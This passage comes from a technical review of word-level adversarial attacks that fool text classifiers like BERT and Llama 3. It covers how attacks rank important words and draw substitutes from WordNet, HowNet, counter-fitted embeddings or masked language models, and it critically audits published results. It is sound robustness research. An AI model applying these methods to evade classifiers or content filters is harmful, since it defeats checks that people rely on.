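3. Locality-sensitive hashing sorts these vectors into groups. It draws five random directions and records, for each vector, whether it points with or against each direction. Vectors with the same five answers go into the same group, and similar vectors usually get the same answers. The attack repeats this 15 times and keeps the sorting with the fewest groups.
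4. The attack submits one randomly chosen text from each group. The largest fall in the correct class's score, multiplied by α, is the word's importance.

If a word's 20 synonyms fall into four groups, the attack needs four queries for that word instead of 20. Across three datasets and two classifiers, the attack used 62% to 74% fewer queries than PWWS, and its success rate fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. Against BERT, though, it changed more words than PWWS did, for example 7.5% instead of 5.2% on IMDB. Maheshwary and colleagues claim at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler, but the reductions in their own results range from 12% to 39%.

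In their test of the separate parts, the version that ranked words by attention alone used 851 queries per IMDB review, compared with 508 for random order. This is odd because computing attention weights takes no queries and that version changed fewer words. Perhaps it still tested every synonym during the ranking. If so, its query count doesn't show how many queries ranking by attention alone would need.

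Another option is LIME, which builds the kind of local explanatory model that LimeAttack uses. It removes several words at a time, so it can detect words that each support the same label on their own. If either "dull" or "lifeless" is enough for a negative label, deleting one of them has almost no effect, so both get a low deletion score. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, used LIME on substitute models to choose words and took synonyms from WordNet. Their main test has one original text ("possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability."), which they altered in 12 ways. Eleven versions fooled BERT, four fooled Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. They don't compare LIME with deletion or count the queries, although LIME needs many predictions to fit its model. They also wrongly claim that PWWS requires gradients,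 when it uses only the classifier's probabilities.

### Searching for important words by halves

Ghosh and Rusert proposed a search that needs fewer queries in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024), because scoring every word slows attacks down and puts them out of reach of researchers with little computing power. BinarySelect removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the correct class's score more, and splits that half again until one word is left. In a 215-word review, it finds a word to replace in about 16 queries instead of 215. It finds only one word at a time, so the attack has to search again for the next. Deleting every word separately takes more queries at first but ranks all the words in the text.

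Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, found that this matters a lot when an attack may change any number of words. In 22 comparisons across four datasets and six classifiers, BinarySelect needed more queries than scoring every word in 21 and the same number in one. They tested several refinements:

- **N-nary selection** splits the text into N parts instead of two.
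- **Hybrid selection** does the same until a part contains no more than 10% of the text's words, and then scores each word in that part. One version makes its first split between sentences.
- **Dynamic selection** chooses N by the length of the text. It sorts validation texts into five length ranges and finds which N needed the fewest queries in each.

The next table shows results on IMDB. Each cell gives the success rate, the average number of queries in successful attacks and the share of words changed.

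| Victim classifier | Every word scored | BinarySelect | Hybrid | Hybrid by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99%, 425, 7% | 98%, 484, 9% | 98%, 392, 8% | 98%, 362, 9% |
| GPT-2 | 90%, 593, 12% | 90%, 652, 13% | 98%, 475, 11% | 98%, 443, 11% |
| Llama 3 | 98%, 430, 7% | 98%, 547, 10% | 100%, 427, 10% | 97%, 454, 10% |

Belde and colleagues report saving up to 25.82% of queries, and illustrate this with a drop on DistilBERT from 484 queries with BinarySelect to 362. Scoring every word needed 425, so the saving over that method is about 15%. On Llama 3, the hybrid method saved three queries but changed 10% of the words instead of 7%, which is not worthwhile if the aim is to keep the text intact. Splitting by sentence used more queries than scoring every word.

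On IMDB, dynamic selection alone needed more queries than scoring every word for five of the six classifiers. Combining it with hybrid selection usually reduced the number of queries, but the success rate was then only 69% on GPT-2 and 73% on GPT-Neo, compared with 90% and 98% for scoring every word. This contradicts Belde and colleagues' conclusion that their methods save queries without reducing success. Hybrid selection is a modest improvement for some classifiers, and a tester should check both the success rate and the share of changed words before switching to it.

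### Whether deletion gives a misleading score

Without "lifeless", the example becomes "a dull and film". A classifier may react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing word, and Maheshwary and colleagues object that the score can't separate the two effects. Replacing the word with a mask token doesn't solve this, because a classifier trained on ordinary reviews has rarely or never processed a text with a gap in it. LIME has the same problem because it also removes words.

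The available evidence suggests that damaging the text by deleting words does little harm in practice. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on BERT, replacing a word with an unknown-word token gave success rates within 1.6 points of those for deletion in all six cases. Both methods damage the text, so comparing deletion with the gradient ranking, which leaves the text intact, is a better test. Deletion did better than the gradient ranking in four cases and worse in two. Maheshwary and colleagues' ranking also avoids damaged texts. If damage were a serious problem, their ranking should find the important words more reliably and need fewer changes, but it changed fewer words than TextFooler in three comparisons and more in three.

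A bigger weakness is that deletion measures the effect of removing a word, while the attack replaces it with a synonym. A word can be very important to the classifier and have no synonym that makes any difference. PWWS tests the synonyms directly, and its score did better than deletion in all six cases. On MR with HowNet, it did better by 20 points but used more than three times as many queries.

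### Important words and meaning

A ranking concentrates the changes on the words the classifier relies on most. These are often the words that express the opinion in a review or identify the topic in a news item. In "a dull and lifeless film", "movie" could replace "film" with almost no change in meaning, but the attack starts with "lifeless", where any replacement changes the criticism at least slightly.

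One of Ren and colleagues' examples begins "Ah man this movie was funny as hell". PWWS changed "funny" to "laughable", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. "Laughable" usually means ridiculous, so the new label was partly justified. Chiramal and Soh ran PWWS on a review that praised a director's "tremendous skill", and it produced "terrible skill", which reverses the opinion.

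Not all words that are important to the classifier carry so much meaning. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, replacing "story" with "plot" made the classifier label a complaint about a television adaptation of *Northanger Abbey* as positive. In a news item about South Korea, PWWS changed "nuclear" to "atomic", and the predicted topic changed from science to world affairs. These examples are much better evidence of a weakness in the classifier, because the replacement means almost the same thing and the original word didn't express an opinion. Belde and colleagues note that classifiers often rely on different features from the ones people consider important.

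### How people choose words

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, studied how 43 crowdworkers tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier by hand. The workers altered 170 IMDB reviews and could see how each change affected the classifier's output. The interface also highlighted words according to how much deleting them would change the classifier's confidence.

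The order in which the workers replaced words was almost unrelated to the words' saliency (correlation −0.05). But attempts that replaced more salient words succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.26 between average saliency and success. Mozes and colleagues take this as support for using saliency in automated attacks. It is weak evidence that people naturally pick salient words, because the interface highlighted those words and nobody recorded whether the workers used the highlighting.

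Mozes and colleagues also compared the workers' choices with those of four automated attacks on the same reviews, including SememePSO, which takes its candidates from HowNet. They counted only altered texts that independent raters judged to have kept their sentiment. In the table, a word carries sentiment if it has a value in a standard sentiment lexicon. The distance is between the vectors of the old and new words in a counter-fitted embedding. The last column shows how much rarer the new words typically were, calculated from the average difference in log frequency.

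| Attacker | Replaced words with sentiment | New words with sentiment | Distance | New word rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.9% | 20.7% | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| TextFooler | 19.8% | 14.2% | 0.57 | 12 |
| Genetic attack | 19.7% | 14.3% | 0.44 | 4.5 |
| BAE | 16.5% | 4.3% | 0.69 | 7.4 |
| SememePSO | 21.8% | 20.8% | 0.66 | 11 |

People replaced sentiment words slightly more often than the automated attacks did, and usually chose another sentiment word as the replacement. When BAE replaced a sentiment word, the new word usually had no sentiment listed in the lexicon. This suggests that the opinion became weaker even in texts that raters still put in the same class. However, the lexicon may lack some rarer words, so the figures could exaggerate that loss.

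The table also limits how much of the damage to meaning we can blame on the ranking. TextFooler ranks words by importance and the genetic attack doesn't, yet sentiment words make up almost the same share of the words they replaced. About four in five of the words TextFooler replaced have no listed sentiment. Mozes and colleagues don't give the share of sentiment words in the original reviews, so we can't tell whether either attack picks them more often than chance would.

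People used 10.9 queries per review on average, while SememePSO needed about 140,000 for each success. The workers could judge whether a word fitted the sentence and didn't need to work through a list of candidates. However, the study covers only one dataset, and Mozes and colleagues had no information about the workers' language skills, which could affect their choice of words and the quality of their replacements.

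## Replacement words from lexicons and word embeddings

After choosing a word to replace, an attack looks up a set of candidate replacements. Later steps can't add to this set, so if it contains no good synonym, the attack must use a bad one or leave the word unchanged. Earlier attacks take their candidates either from a hand-written lexicon or from word vectors computed from a large collection of text. Both methods ignore the sentence around the word, which causes much of the loss of meaning.

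### WordNet and the senses of a word

WordNet groups words by sense. Each sense has a definition and a synonym set, the words that can express it. A word with several senses belongs to several sets. Chiang and Lee show why this matters with the movie review "I highly recommend it".

| Sense of "recommend" | Synonym set | Result in the review |
|---|---|---|
| express a good opinion of | recommend, commend | "I highly commend it" |
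| push for something | recommend, urge, advocate | "I highly urge it" or "I highly advocate it" |

The reviewer means the first sense, so only "commend" fits. "Urge" and "advocate" could replace "recommend" when a travel agent recommends staying at home.

PWWS does not distinguish between a word's senses. Its candidate set is the union of the synonym sets for all of them, so for "recommend" it contains "commend", "urge" and "advocate". PWWS chooses among these using only the classifier's output. This probably makes the problem worse, because a word from the wrong sense tends to change the sentence more and is therefore more likely to affect the classifier.

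In two examples from Ren and colleagues, replacing one word in a review turned a positive label negative. One replacement changed "a great show" to "a big show", and the other changed a "fantastic" show to a "tremendous" one. The classifier was wrong both times, since the rest of each review is still favourable. Only the second replacement kept the original meaning, because "big" is a synonym of "great" in the sense of size, not quality.

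Their comparison of WordNet-based attacks on a single review shows more of what the candidate sets contain. The attack that picks synonyms at random turned "a small love story" into "a belittled honey taradiddle" and "well shot" into "comfortably hit". PWWS had no better words to choose from, but its text reads much better because it needed to change only one word.

### Names and numbers

WordNet has no synonyms for many proper nouns, so Ren and colleagues added a rule for named entities, such as people, places and organisations. PWWS searches a labelled dataset for entities of the same type that never occur in texts of the correct class, and adds the most frequent one to the candidate set. For a city named in a sports report, the added candidate might be a city that appears only in business news.

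Swapping one city's name for another makes a news item report a different event, though Ren and colleagues say that such a swap changes the meaning only slightly. The rule is also designed to pick a name that the classifier is likely to associate with another class. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that skips named entities because changing them is likely to change the meaning.

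The single change in the review with the love story seems to come from this rule. PWWS replaced "1/10" with "7" in "i gave this movie 1/10", and the label changed from negative to positive. The other attacks in the comparison also turned 3, 8 or 10 into 7. No list of synonyms would suggest these replacements, so the rule presumably treats numbers as a type of entity. The review is still negative about the film, but the score was its clearest statement of opinion, and it is reasonable for a classifier to treat a 7 as a sign of approval.

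TextAttack leaves the rule out of its version of PWWS because the rule requires the whole dataset and the correct labels in advance. Results published under the name "PWWS" can therefore come from two attacks with different candidate sets.

### How often PWWS picks the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee measured how common the sense error is. They took 4,140 adversarial texts that TextAttack's version of PWWS had produced from AG's News against a BERT classifier, with a success rate of 57.25%. They used a program to label the sense that each of the 26,600 replaced words had in its original sentence. They then checked whether the replacement came from the synonym set for that sense, came from the set for another sense, or was just another form of the same word, such as a noun made from a verb. Their appendix divides the same swaps slightly differently and adds a category for replacements that fit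 none of these.

| Type of replacement | Main analysis | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used | 20.2% | 16.2% |
| Synonym in another sense | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Different form of the same word | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Other | not counted | 6.7% |

By the main count, the average adversarial text has about six replacement words. One is a synonym for the original word in the sense used in the text, and nearly five are synonyms for it in a different sense. The share in the right sense was between 15.7% and 16.8% for the three other classifiers covered in the appendix.

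Chiang and Lee printed the first and last successful texts in the collection to avoid picking unusually bad examples. In one, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood now analysed "his lineage". In the other, a headline about a company, "Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". The word "A" in that headline became "amp", presumably because "a" can stand for ampere. TextAttack's version of PWWS is supposed to leave stop words unchanged, but perhaps it missed this one because of the capital letter.

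A part-of-speech check, which PWWS lacks, would easily prevent some of these errors. It would have rejected the noun "bailiwick" as a replacement for "study", which is a verb in the headline. But "world" and "cosmos" are both nouns, so only a check on word sense would catch that swap.

The exact percentages are uncertain, mainly because they depend on the program that assigned the word senses. Chiang and Lee used the one in NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, and don't report its accuracy. If a program guessed at random among five senses, it would count even a perfect synonym as a mismatch about four times out of five. The printed examples suggest that real mismatches are common, but someone would have to check a sample by hand to tell whether the true share of good synonyms is nearer 20% or 40%.

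Using WordNet as the standard can accept poor replacements and reject good ones. A synonym from the right set can still sound wrong next to the other words, as "highly commend" does slightly. WordNet also divides some meanings so finely that most readers would accept a synonym from a neighbouring sense. Chiang and Lee acknowledge the first problem but argue that a replacement must at least be a WordNet synonym.

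The audit also does not easily yield a corrected success rate. The 57.25% would fall if PWWS could use only synonyms in the right sense, but the classifier would still change its label for some texts after fewer or different swaps. The figures also don't show whether PWWS is biased toward the wrong sense or picks it so often because most of the available synonyms belong to other senses.

Chiang and Lee's first recommendation is to consider a word's sense before looking up its synonyms. This would shrink candidate sets that are already small, and many words would have no candidates left. An attack that did this would appear weaker in a results table, which may be one reason the simpler lookup is still used. Chiramal and Soh's attack still has no step for choosing the sense, and one of their examples replaces "Average" with "average".

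### HowNet and SememePSO

HowNet describes what words mean instead of listing their synonyms. It labels each sense of a word with sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning. It uses about 2,000 sememes to label more than 100,000 English and Chinese words.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, used HowNet to find replacement words for SememePSO, which searches by particle swarm optimisation (PSO). They reason that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, so they let one word replace another if both have the same part of speech and at least one sense of the first has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the second.

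This rule allows the same error as PWWS, because the matching sense need not be the one used in the sentence. HowNet also uses so few sememes to describe so many words that words can have identical labels when they only belong to the same category. In Zang and colleagues' example, "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped", WordNet has no synonym for "pie", while HowNet offers 63 candidates, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "pizza", "chocolate" and, oddly, "break".

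Zang and colleagues consider many of these replacements appropriate. They are appropriate if the aim is only to preserve the label, since a sentence about a cheese dish is as positive or negative as one about a pie dish. But "cheese" doesn't mean "pie", so their own example contradicts their claim that sememes, unlike embeddings, don't produce words that are related but not similar in meaning.

### Why word vectors confuse opposites

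An embedding gives each word a vector, usually with a few hundred numbers. The standard methods learn these vectors from the contexts in which words occur, on the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. But antonyms also appear in similar contexts. Almost any words that can surround "expensive" in "The hotel was expensive" can also surround "inexpensive", so the two words get very similar vectors.

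*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the correction that the genetic attack and TextFooler use. Counter-fitting takes word vectors that have already been trained and adjusts them using lists of synonym and antonym pairs, pulling synonyms closer together and pushing antonyms apart. The table shows the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, before and after counter-fitting.

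| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The opposites are gone, but "afford" can't replace "expensive" in any sentence, and "BBC" is hardly a synonym of "British".

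### The counter-fitting objective

Counter-fitting measures the distance between two vectors as one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The method minimises the sum of three loss terms. A prime marks a vector after it has moved.

**Push antonyms apart.** For every antonym pair (u, w), add

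max(0, δ − d(u′, w′)), with δ = 1

Two antonyms whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 are at a distance of 0.2 and add 0.8 to the loss. They add nothing once their vectors are at right angles, so the method makes antonyms look unrelated but doesn't force them to point in opposite directions.

**Pull synonyms together.** For every synonym pair (u, w), add

max(0, d(u′, w′) − γ), with γ = 0

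With γ at zero, this cost disappears only when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

**Keep the original neighbourhood.** For every word i and every word j that was within a distance of 0.2 of it at the start, add

max(0, d(i′, j′) − d(i, j))

This term adds a penalty when words that were originally neighbours move further apart, but not when they move closer together. Without it, a word that moved towards its synonym would move away from its other neighbours, and the information from the original texts would gradually be lost.

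Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms of the objective equal weight and made 20 passes over the data, which took less than two minutes on a laptop. The third term also spreads corrections to words on neither list. For example, the vectors for "happiness" and "luck" were much too similar before counter-fitting, and the method corrected this even though the lists did not contain the pair.

### How much counter-fitting corrects

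The vocabulary contained the 76,427 most frequent words in a collection of film subtitles, and the lists supplied 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs. On average, each word is in only 0.83 synonym pairs (2 × 31,828 / 76,427). An attack that retrieves 50 neighbours for a word therefore gets nearly all of them from the original vectors, where closeness often means only that two words occur in similar contexts.

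The word vectors that TextFooler uses are a counter-fitted version of Paragram-SL999, although many papers describe them as counter-fitted GloVe. The makers of Paragram-SL999 had already trained it on a large database of paraphrases. Mrkšić and colleagues compared the vectors' similarities with human ratings of word pairs and found that counter-fitting with synonyms and antonyms raised the rank correlation from 0.69 to 0.74, compared with 0.78 for the average human rater. Using only antonyms from WordNet produced the whole gain, while using only synonyms lowered the correlation to 0.68.

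Even so, some false synonyms were rated too similar, such as "groom" and "bride" or "dinner" and "breakfast". Such pairs are dangerous in an attack because the words have the same part of speech and fit the same sentences.

*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) explains that counter-fitting pulls two synonyms together regardless of where the rest of the vocabulary is. A later method, ATTRACT-REPEL, moves a pair of synonyms only if one is not clearly closer to the other than another nearby word is. The standard attacks still use the counter-fitted vectors.

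### Looking up neighbours

To build a candidate set, an attack calculates the cosine between the word's vector and every other vector in the vocabulary. It keeps up to N of the closest words whose cosine is above a minimum δ (different from the δ in counter-fitting). Jin and colleagues set N to 50 and δ to 0.7 for TextFooler, and describe this as a balance between variety and similarity.

Most people run TextAttack's version of TextFooler, which has a looser setting. It also takes up to 50 neighbours, but its minimum cosine is 0.5, the value that Chiang and Lee also give for TextFooler. The difference may come from the code that Jin and colleagues released, in which case their own results would also use the looser setting. Anyone comparing two TextFooler results should check the value in the code rather than rely on the paper.

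Lowering the minimum cosine similarity from 0.7 to 0.5 widens the permitted angle from about 46 to 60 degrees. This makes no difference to a word that already has 50 neighbours above 0.7, because the lookup returns at most 50. A word with only five neighbours above 0.7 might go from five candidates to 50. The lower minimum therefore adds the most candidates for words with few close neighbours, which are often the words with no good synonym.

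The genetic attack limits the distance between the vectors of a word and its replacement, and uses a language model to reject words that don't fit the context. When Zang and colleagues relaxed both limits, the attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. But among the texts that fooled BERT, the share that human raters still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Because they relaxed both limits together, the results don't show how much of this drop came from allowing more distant neighbours.

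### One vector for all senses

A lexicon lists the senses of a word separately, but an attack like PWWS ignores these distinctions. An ordinary word embedding doesn't separate senses at all. It gives each spelling one vector that combines all the contexts in which the word occurs, and the word's neighbours reflect that mixture.

Chiang and Lee list the 30 nearest neighbours of several words in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". The neighbours of "private" include "personal", "secretive" and "soldier". Those of "sets" include "establishes", but also "gambling", "toys" and "playing". Those of "team" include "squad" and "group", but also "computers", "appliance" and "chore". Zang and colleagues' embedding candidates for "pie" include "shoemaker", probably because a cobbler can be either a dessert or a person who mends shoes.

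The lists also contain foreign words, such as "jeu" for "sets" and "grupo" for "team". These probably come from the subtitles that supplied the vocabulary. TextFooler turned the headline into "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline" and the start of the story below it into "para second squad of rocketeers". TextAttack's documentation and Jin and colleagues' description of their method still call the neighbours "synonyms".

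Jin and colleagues are more critical in their error analysis, where they describe three kinds of mistake:

- **Wrong sense.** "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". To show can mean to give evidence of something, which is close to testifying, but the man in the sentence is holding out money.
- **Wrong grammar.** "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues point out that "biking" can be a noun or a verb. According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler's part-of-speech check also lets nouns replace verbs and the reverse, which is looser than the rule in the paper.
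- **A change that matters for the task.** In textual entailment, the premise "a kid with red hat is running" supports the statement "a kid is running". If "girl" replaces "kid", the premise no longer supports the statement, since the kid may be a boy. The correct answer has changed from entailment to neutral, so a classifier that changes its answer in the same way is right.

The last example would do little harm in a film review, where the sentiment is the same whether or not the child is a girl. How close two words need to be depends on the task, so a fixed cosine threshold can't suit every task.

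Jin and colleagues also admit that the neighbours are "noisy" and rely on their sentence encoder to remove the worst. Without the encoder, the attack changed "very expressive" faces to "very diction" faces, while with it the attack chose "very affective", which is the right part of speech but still the wrong word.

### Coverage and number of candidates

WordNet contains only what its editors included, so it can miss synonyms, as it does for "pie". An embedding has neighbours for every word in its vocabulary, whether or not any of them is a synonym. Replacing names with their neighbours is especially risky, because countries or companies of the same kind appear in similar contexts and so become neighbours. In a news item about painkillers, TextFooler changed "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia", changing both the illness and the country.

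Counter-fitting offers a possible remedy. Mrkšić and colleagues also adapted their vectors to a restaurant-booking system, where confusing "Chinese" with "Indian" would be a serious error, by listing all the cuisines as antonyms of one another. Someone testing a news classifier could do the same with countries and then repeat the procedure, which takes two minutes.

Zang and colleagues compared three sources of candidates, using the greedy search from PWWS for each. The table gives the average number of candidates per word and the success rate against BERT.

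| Source of candidates | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding with language-model filter | 3.4; 62.5% | 3.3; 56.2% | 3.4; 42.4% |
| WordNet | 3.6; 73.0% | 3.1; 64.6% | 3.1; 52.7% |
| HowNet | 13.9; 80.5% | 11.0; 74.8% | 12.9; 66.3% |

HowNet's advantage probably comes mostly from offering about four times as many words. WordNet did better than the third source even though it offered about the same number of candidates, perhaps because its synonyms from the wrong senses disturb the classifier more than neighbours that a language model has checked against the context.

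The embedding figures are for the genetic attack, which starts with only eight neighbours. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the attack's language-model filter removes about 65% of the candidates, which would leave about three. TextFooler starts with as many as 50 and has no such filter, so the table doesn't show that embeddings offer few candidates in general. Zang and colleagues also tested the three sources with other search methods, but the rows for HowNet with a genetic search and the embedding with a swarm search are identical in all six figures, so one of them is almost certainly a copying error.

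A larger candidate set didn't clearly make the results worse for readers. When people labelled altered SST-2 texts from three complete attacks on BERT, they chose the original label for 74.5% of texts from the genetic attack, 72.0% from SememePSO and 66.5% from the WordNet attack. The differences between the attacks were not statistically significant, and all three scored clearly below the unaltered texts, at 90.0%. However, the raters judged only the sentiment, so replacing "pie" with "cheese" would not have lowered SememePSO's score.

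Embeddings look much worse when judged by WordNet. Chiang and Lee found that only 4.1% of TextFooler's 49,510 swaps against BERT on AG's News were WordNet synonyms in any sense, and that a word's 30 nearest neighbours included only about one synonym on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because PWWS can draw only on WordNet while TextFooler can find acceptable words that WordNet doesn't list. In the item about painkillers, "cardiovascular problems" became "cardiovascular woes", which a newspaper might well print. But the same item changed "Doctors in the United States" to "Medecine in the United Nations", and changes like that are too frequent for gaps in WordNet to be the main reason for the low percentage.

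### Grammatical form

Lexicons list words in their base form, so an attack that replaces "recommends" has to reduce it to "recommend", look up that form, and put the ending back on the replacement. SememePSO does this. In Zang and colleagues' tests against BERT on SST-2, its texts had 2.0% more grammatical errors than the originals, compared with 4.1% for the WordNet attack and 5.1% for the genetic attack. SememePSO also changed slightly fewer words, which explains part of the difference.

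An embedding has a separate vector for each inflected form of a word, so the correct form is often available. The neighbours of "sets" include "defines" and "determines", which fit the headline's grammar, but also "define", "defined" and "defining". Cosine similarity doesn't depend on which form fits the sentence. A part-of-speech check that only separates verbs from nouns doesn't rule out the wrong forms either, because they are all verbs.

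Raising the minimum cosine can even make this worse, because a word's other forms are often closer to it than its synonyms are. The stricter version of TextFooler, which requires a cosine of 0.9, turned "Recall Vote" into "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" into "world oil marketed". These texts keep most of the original meaning, but the errors are obvious to a reader.

### Languages with poorer lexicons

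PWWS needs a large lexicon that separates word senses, and SememePSO needs sememe labels for the language of the text. Both take a great deal of expert work to build. For a language without these resources, embeddings seem the easier choice, because they need only a large amount of ordinary text and lists of synonyms and antonyms. Vectors learned from text alone would offer "west" for "east", and counter-fitting uses the lists to prevent this. The lists are still a kind of lexicon, but they are much easier to make than a full WordNet.

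*Morph-fitting* (2017) replaces the lexicon with simple rules about word forms, written separately for each language, and passes the resulting pairs to ATTRACT-REPEL. The method can push "inexpensive" away from "expensive" because the prefix marks them as opposites, but the rules miss "cheap" and "expensive", whose spelling doesn't show the relation. The method also pulls different forms of one word together, which is useful for many purposes but would fill an attack's candidate sets with words that have the wrong endings, especially in languages with many inflected forms.

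Another option is to use word pairs that link two languages, so that a language with few resources can use the lexicon of one with more. Neither approach was designed for attacks, and vectors that are better for judging similarity don't necessarily provide safe replacements. Chiang and Lee studied only English and are cautious about other languages, but they expect these methods to have the same faults there.

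## Replacement words from transformer models

A lexicon or word embedding offers the same candidates for a word wherever it occurs, while a masked language model such as BERT produces a new list for each sentence. BERT's makers trained it on a large body of text, about two billion words by Garg and Ramakrishnan's account, by hiding words and having the model predict each one from the words on both sides.

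An attacker can find replacements by using a transformer model to predict a missing word. The model takes a sentence with a gap in it and scores every entry in its vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in the usual version of BERT. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the attack keeps the most probable entries as its candidate set. This takes no queries to the victim classifier.

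Researchers expected replacements from masked language models to be fluent, because the training rewards words that fit the grammar and the neighbouring words. They also expected the replacements to suit the sense in which the original word was used. In their restaurant example, Garg and Ramakrishnan wanted "poor" to be replaced with "terrible" instead of "broke". Li and colleagues write that the nature of a masked language model also preserves most of the meaning. Nothing in the training supports that claim, since it rewards probable words whether or not they mean the same as the words they replace.

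### BERT-Attack: predicting with the word in view

BERT-Attack feeds BERT the original sentence, without masking the word to be replaced, and takes the K most probable vocabulary entries at each position. This works because BERT's training sometimes required it to predict a word that was still in the text. The original word usually ranks high, and related words tend to follow it.

Leaving the text intact also saves time, because one pass through BERT gives the candidates for every position. Li and colleagues report 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for the genetic attack. But BERT predicts all the candidates from the original sentence. If the attack changes two neighbouring words, it never uses BERT to check whether the second replacement fits beside the first.

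Rare words need an extra step because BERT splits them into pieces, such as "em", "bed", "ding" and "s" for "embeddings". BERT-Attack takes K predictions for each of the t pieces, which gives K^t combinations, and joins the pieces in each combination. It then ranks the combinations by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the pieces, and keeps the K combinations with the lowest values. With K = 48, a word in two pieces has 2,304 combinations and one in four pieces has about 5.3 million, so the full procedure is practical only for words with few pieces. Low perplexity means only that the pieces are a likely sequence, so the new word may not be a synonym of the old one.

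Replacing words that BERT splits into pieces helps the attack. When Li and colleagues skipped these words, the classifier's accuracy after the attack rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI. The attack also had to change slightly more words.

### BAE: hiding the word and inserting others

BAE replaces the word with a mask token, so BERT predicts a substitute without seeing the original. BAE runs a new prediction for each position, with all earlier changes already in the text. This takes more computation than BERT-Attack's single pass, but each new word at least fits the altered sentence.

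BAE can also place a mask token to the left or right of a word and insert whatever BERT predicts there. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions: one only replaces words, one only inserts them, one does whichever works better at each position, and one replaces a word and then inserts another next to it.

BAE's replacement attack alone was not very strong against BERT classifiers. On MR it lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, compared with 30.7% for TextFooler, which was also stronger on five of the other six datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that the words BERT predicts may not disturb a classifier built from the same BERT very much. Insertion alone lowered accuracy on MR to 32.1%, and combining replacement with insertion lowered it to 19.2%. Whether BAE beats TextFooler therefore depends on which version of BAE is used.

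Inserting words leaves the original words in place but adds claims. "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative. The new sentence contains more praise than the original, so the negative label is clearly wrong, even though "film platform" makes little sense. The replacement-only version of the attack produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which is fluent but less enthusiastic.

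### CLARE: replacing, inserting and merging

A different group, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE. At every position it considers three actions:

1. **Replace** the word with a mask token and fill the gap.
2. **Insert** a mask token after the word and fill it.
3. **Merge** the word and the next one into a single gap and fill that. "New York" can become "York", so merging can also delete a word. CLARE merges only within noun phrases, because this gives more grammatical results.

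A candidate z must have a probability in the gap above a threshold k, and the new text's similarity to the original must exceed a threshold ℓ. Of the candidates that meet both conditions, CLARE picks the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability under the victim classifier. It keeps the best of the three actions at each position, then applies these actions one by one, strongest first, until the label changes. CLARE therefore ranks positions by how the actual replacement affects the classifier, as PWWS does, rather than by the effect of removing the word.

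With a probability threshold, the number of candidates depends on the sentence. If only three words are likely in a gap, CLARE gets at most three candidates, while a fixed K would fill the rest of the list with unlikely words. Li and colleagues tried a similar cut-off in BERT-Attack on IMDB. It reduced queries per review from 454 to 440 and raised accuracy after the attack by one point.

The next table compares the three generators. Some of the settings come from Chiang and Lee.

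| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the model | Original sentence, no mask | Mask in place of a word or beside it | Mask in place of one or two words, or after a word |
| Model | BERT | BERT | A smaller version of RoBERTa |
| Candidates kept | Top 48 | Top 50 | Probability above 0.005, about 42 on average |
| Sentence used for the predictions | Original | Text as altered so far | Original |
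| Changes allowed | Replace | Replace, insert | Replace, insert, merge |

Chiang and Lee reverse the inputs, describing BERT-Attack as using the masked one and BAE the unmasked one. Li, Zhang and colleagues also describe BERT-Attack as filling masks. The original papers make clear that BAE uses the masked input and BERT-Attack the unmasked one. The confusion may come from BERT-Attack's use of a mask token when it ranks words by importance.

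### How fluent the results are

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks against a BERT classifier on AG's News. They measured fluency as perplexity under GPT-2, a small generative language model, and counted new grammatical errors with a grammar checker. The original texts had a perplexity of 62.8.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | New grammatical errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
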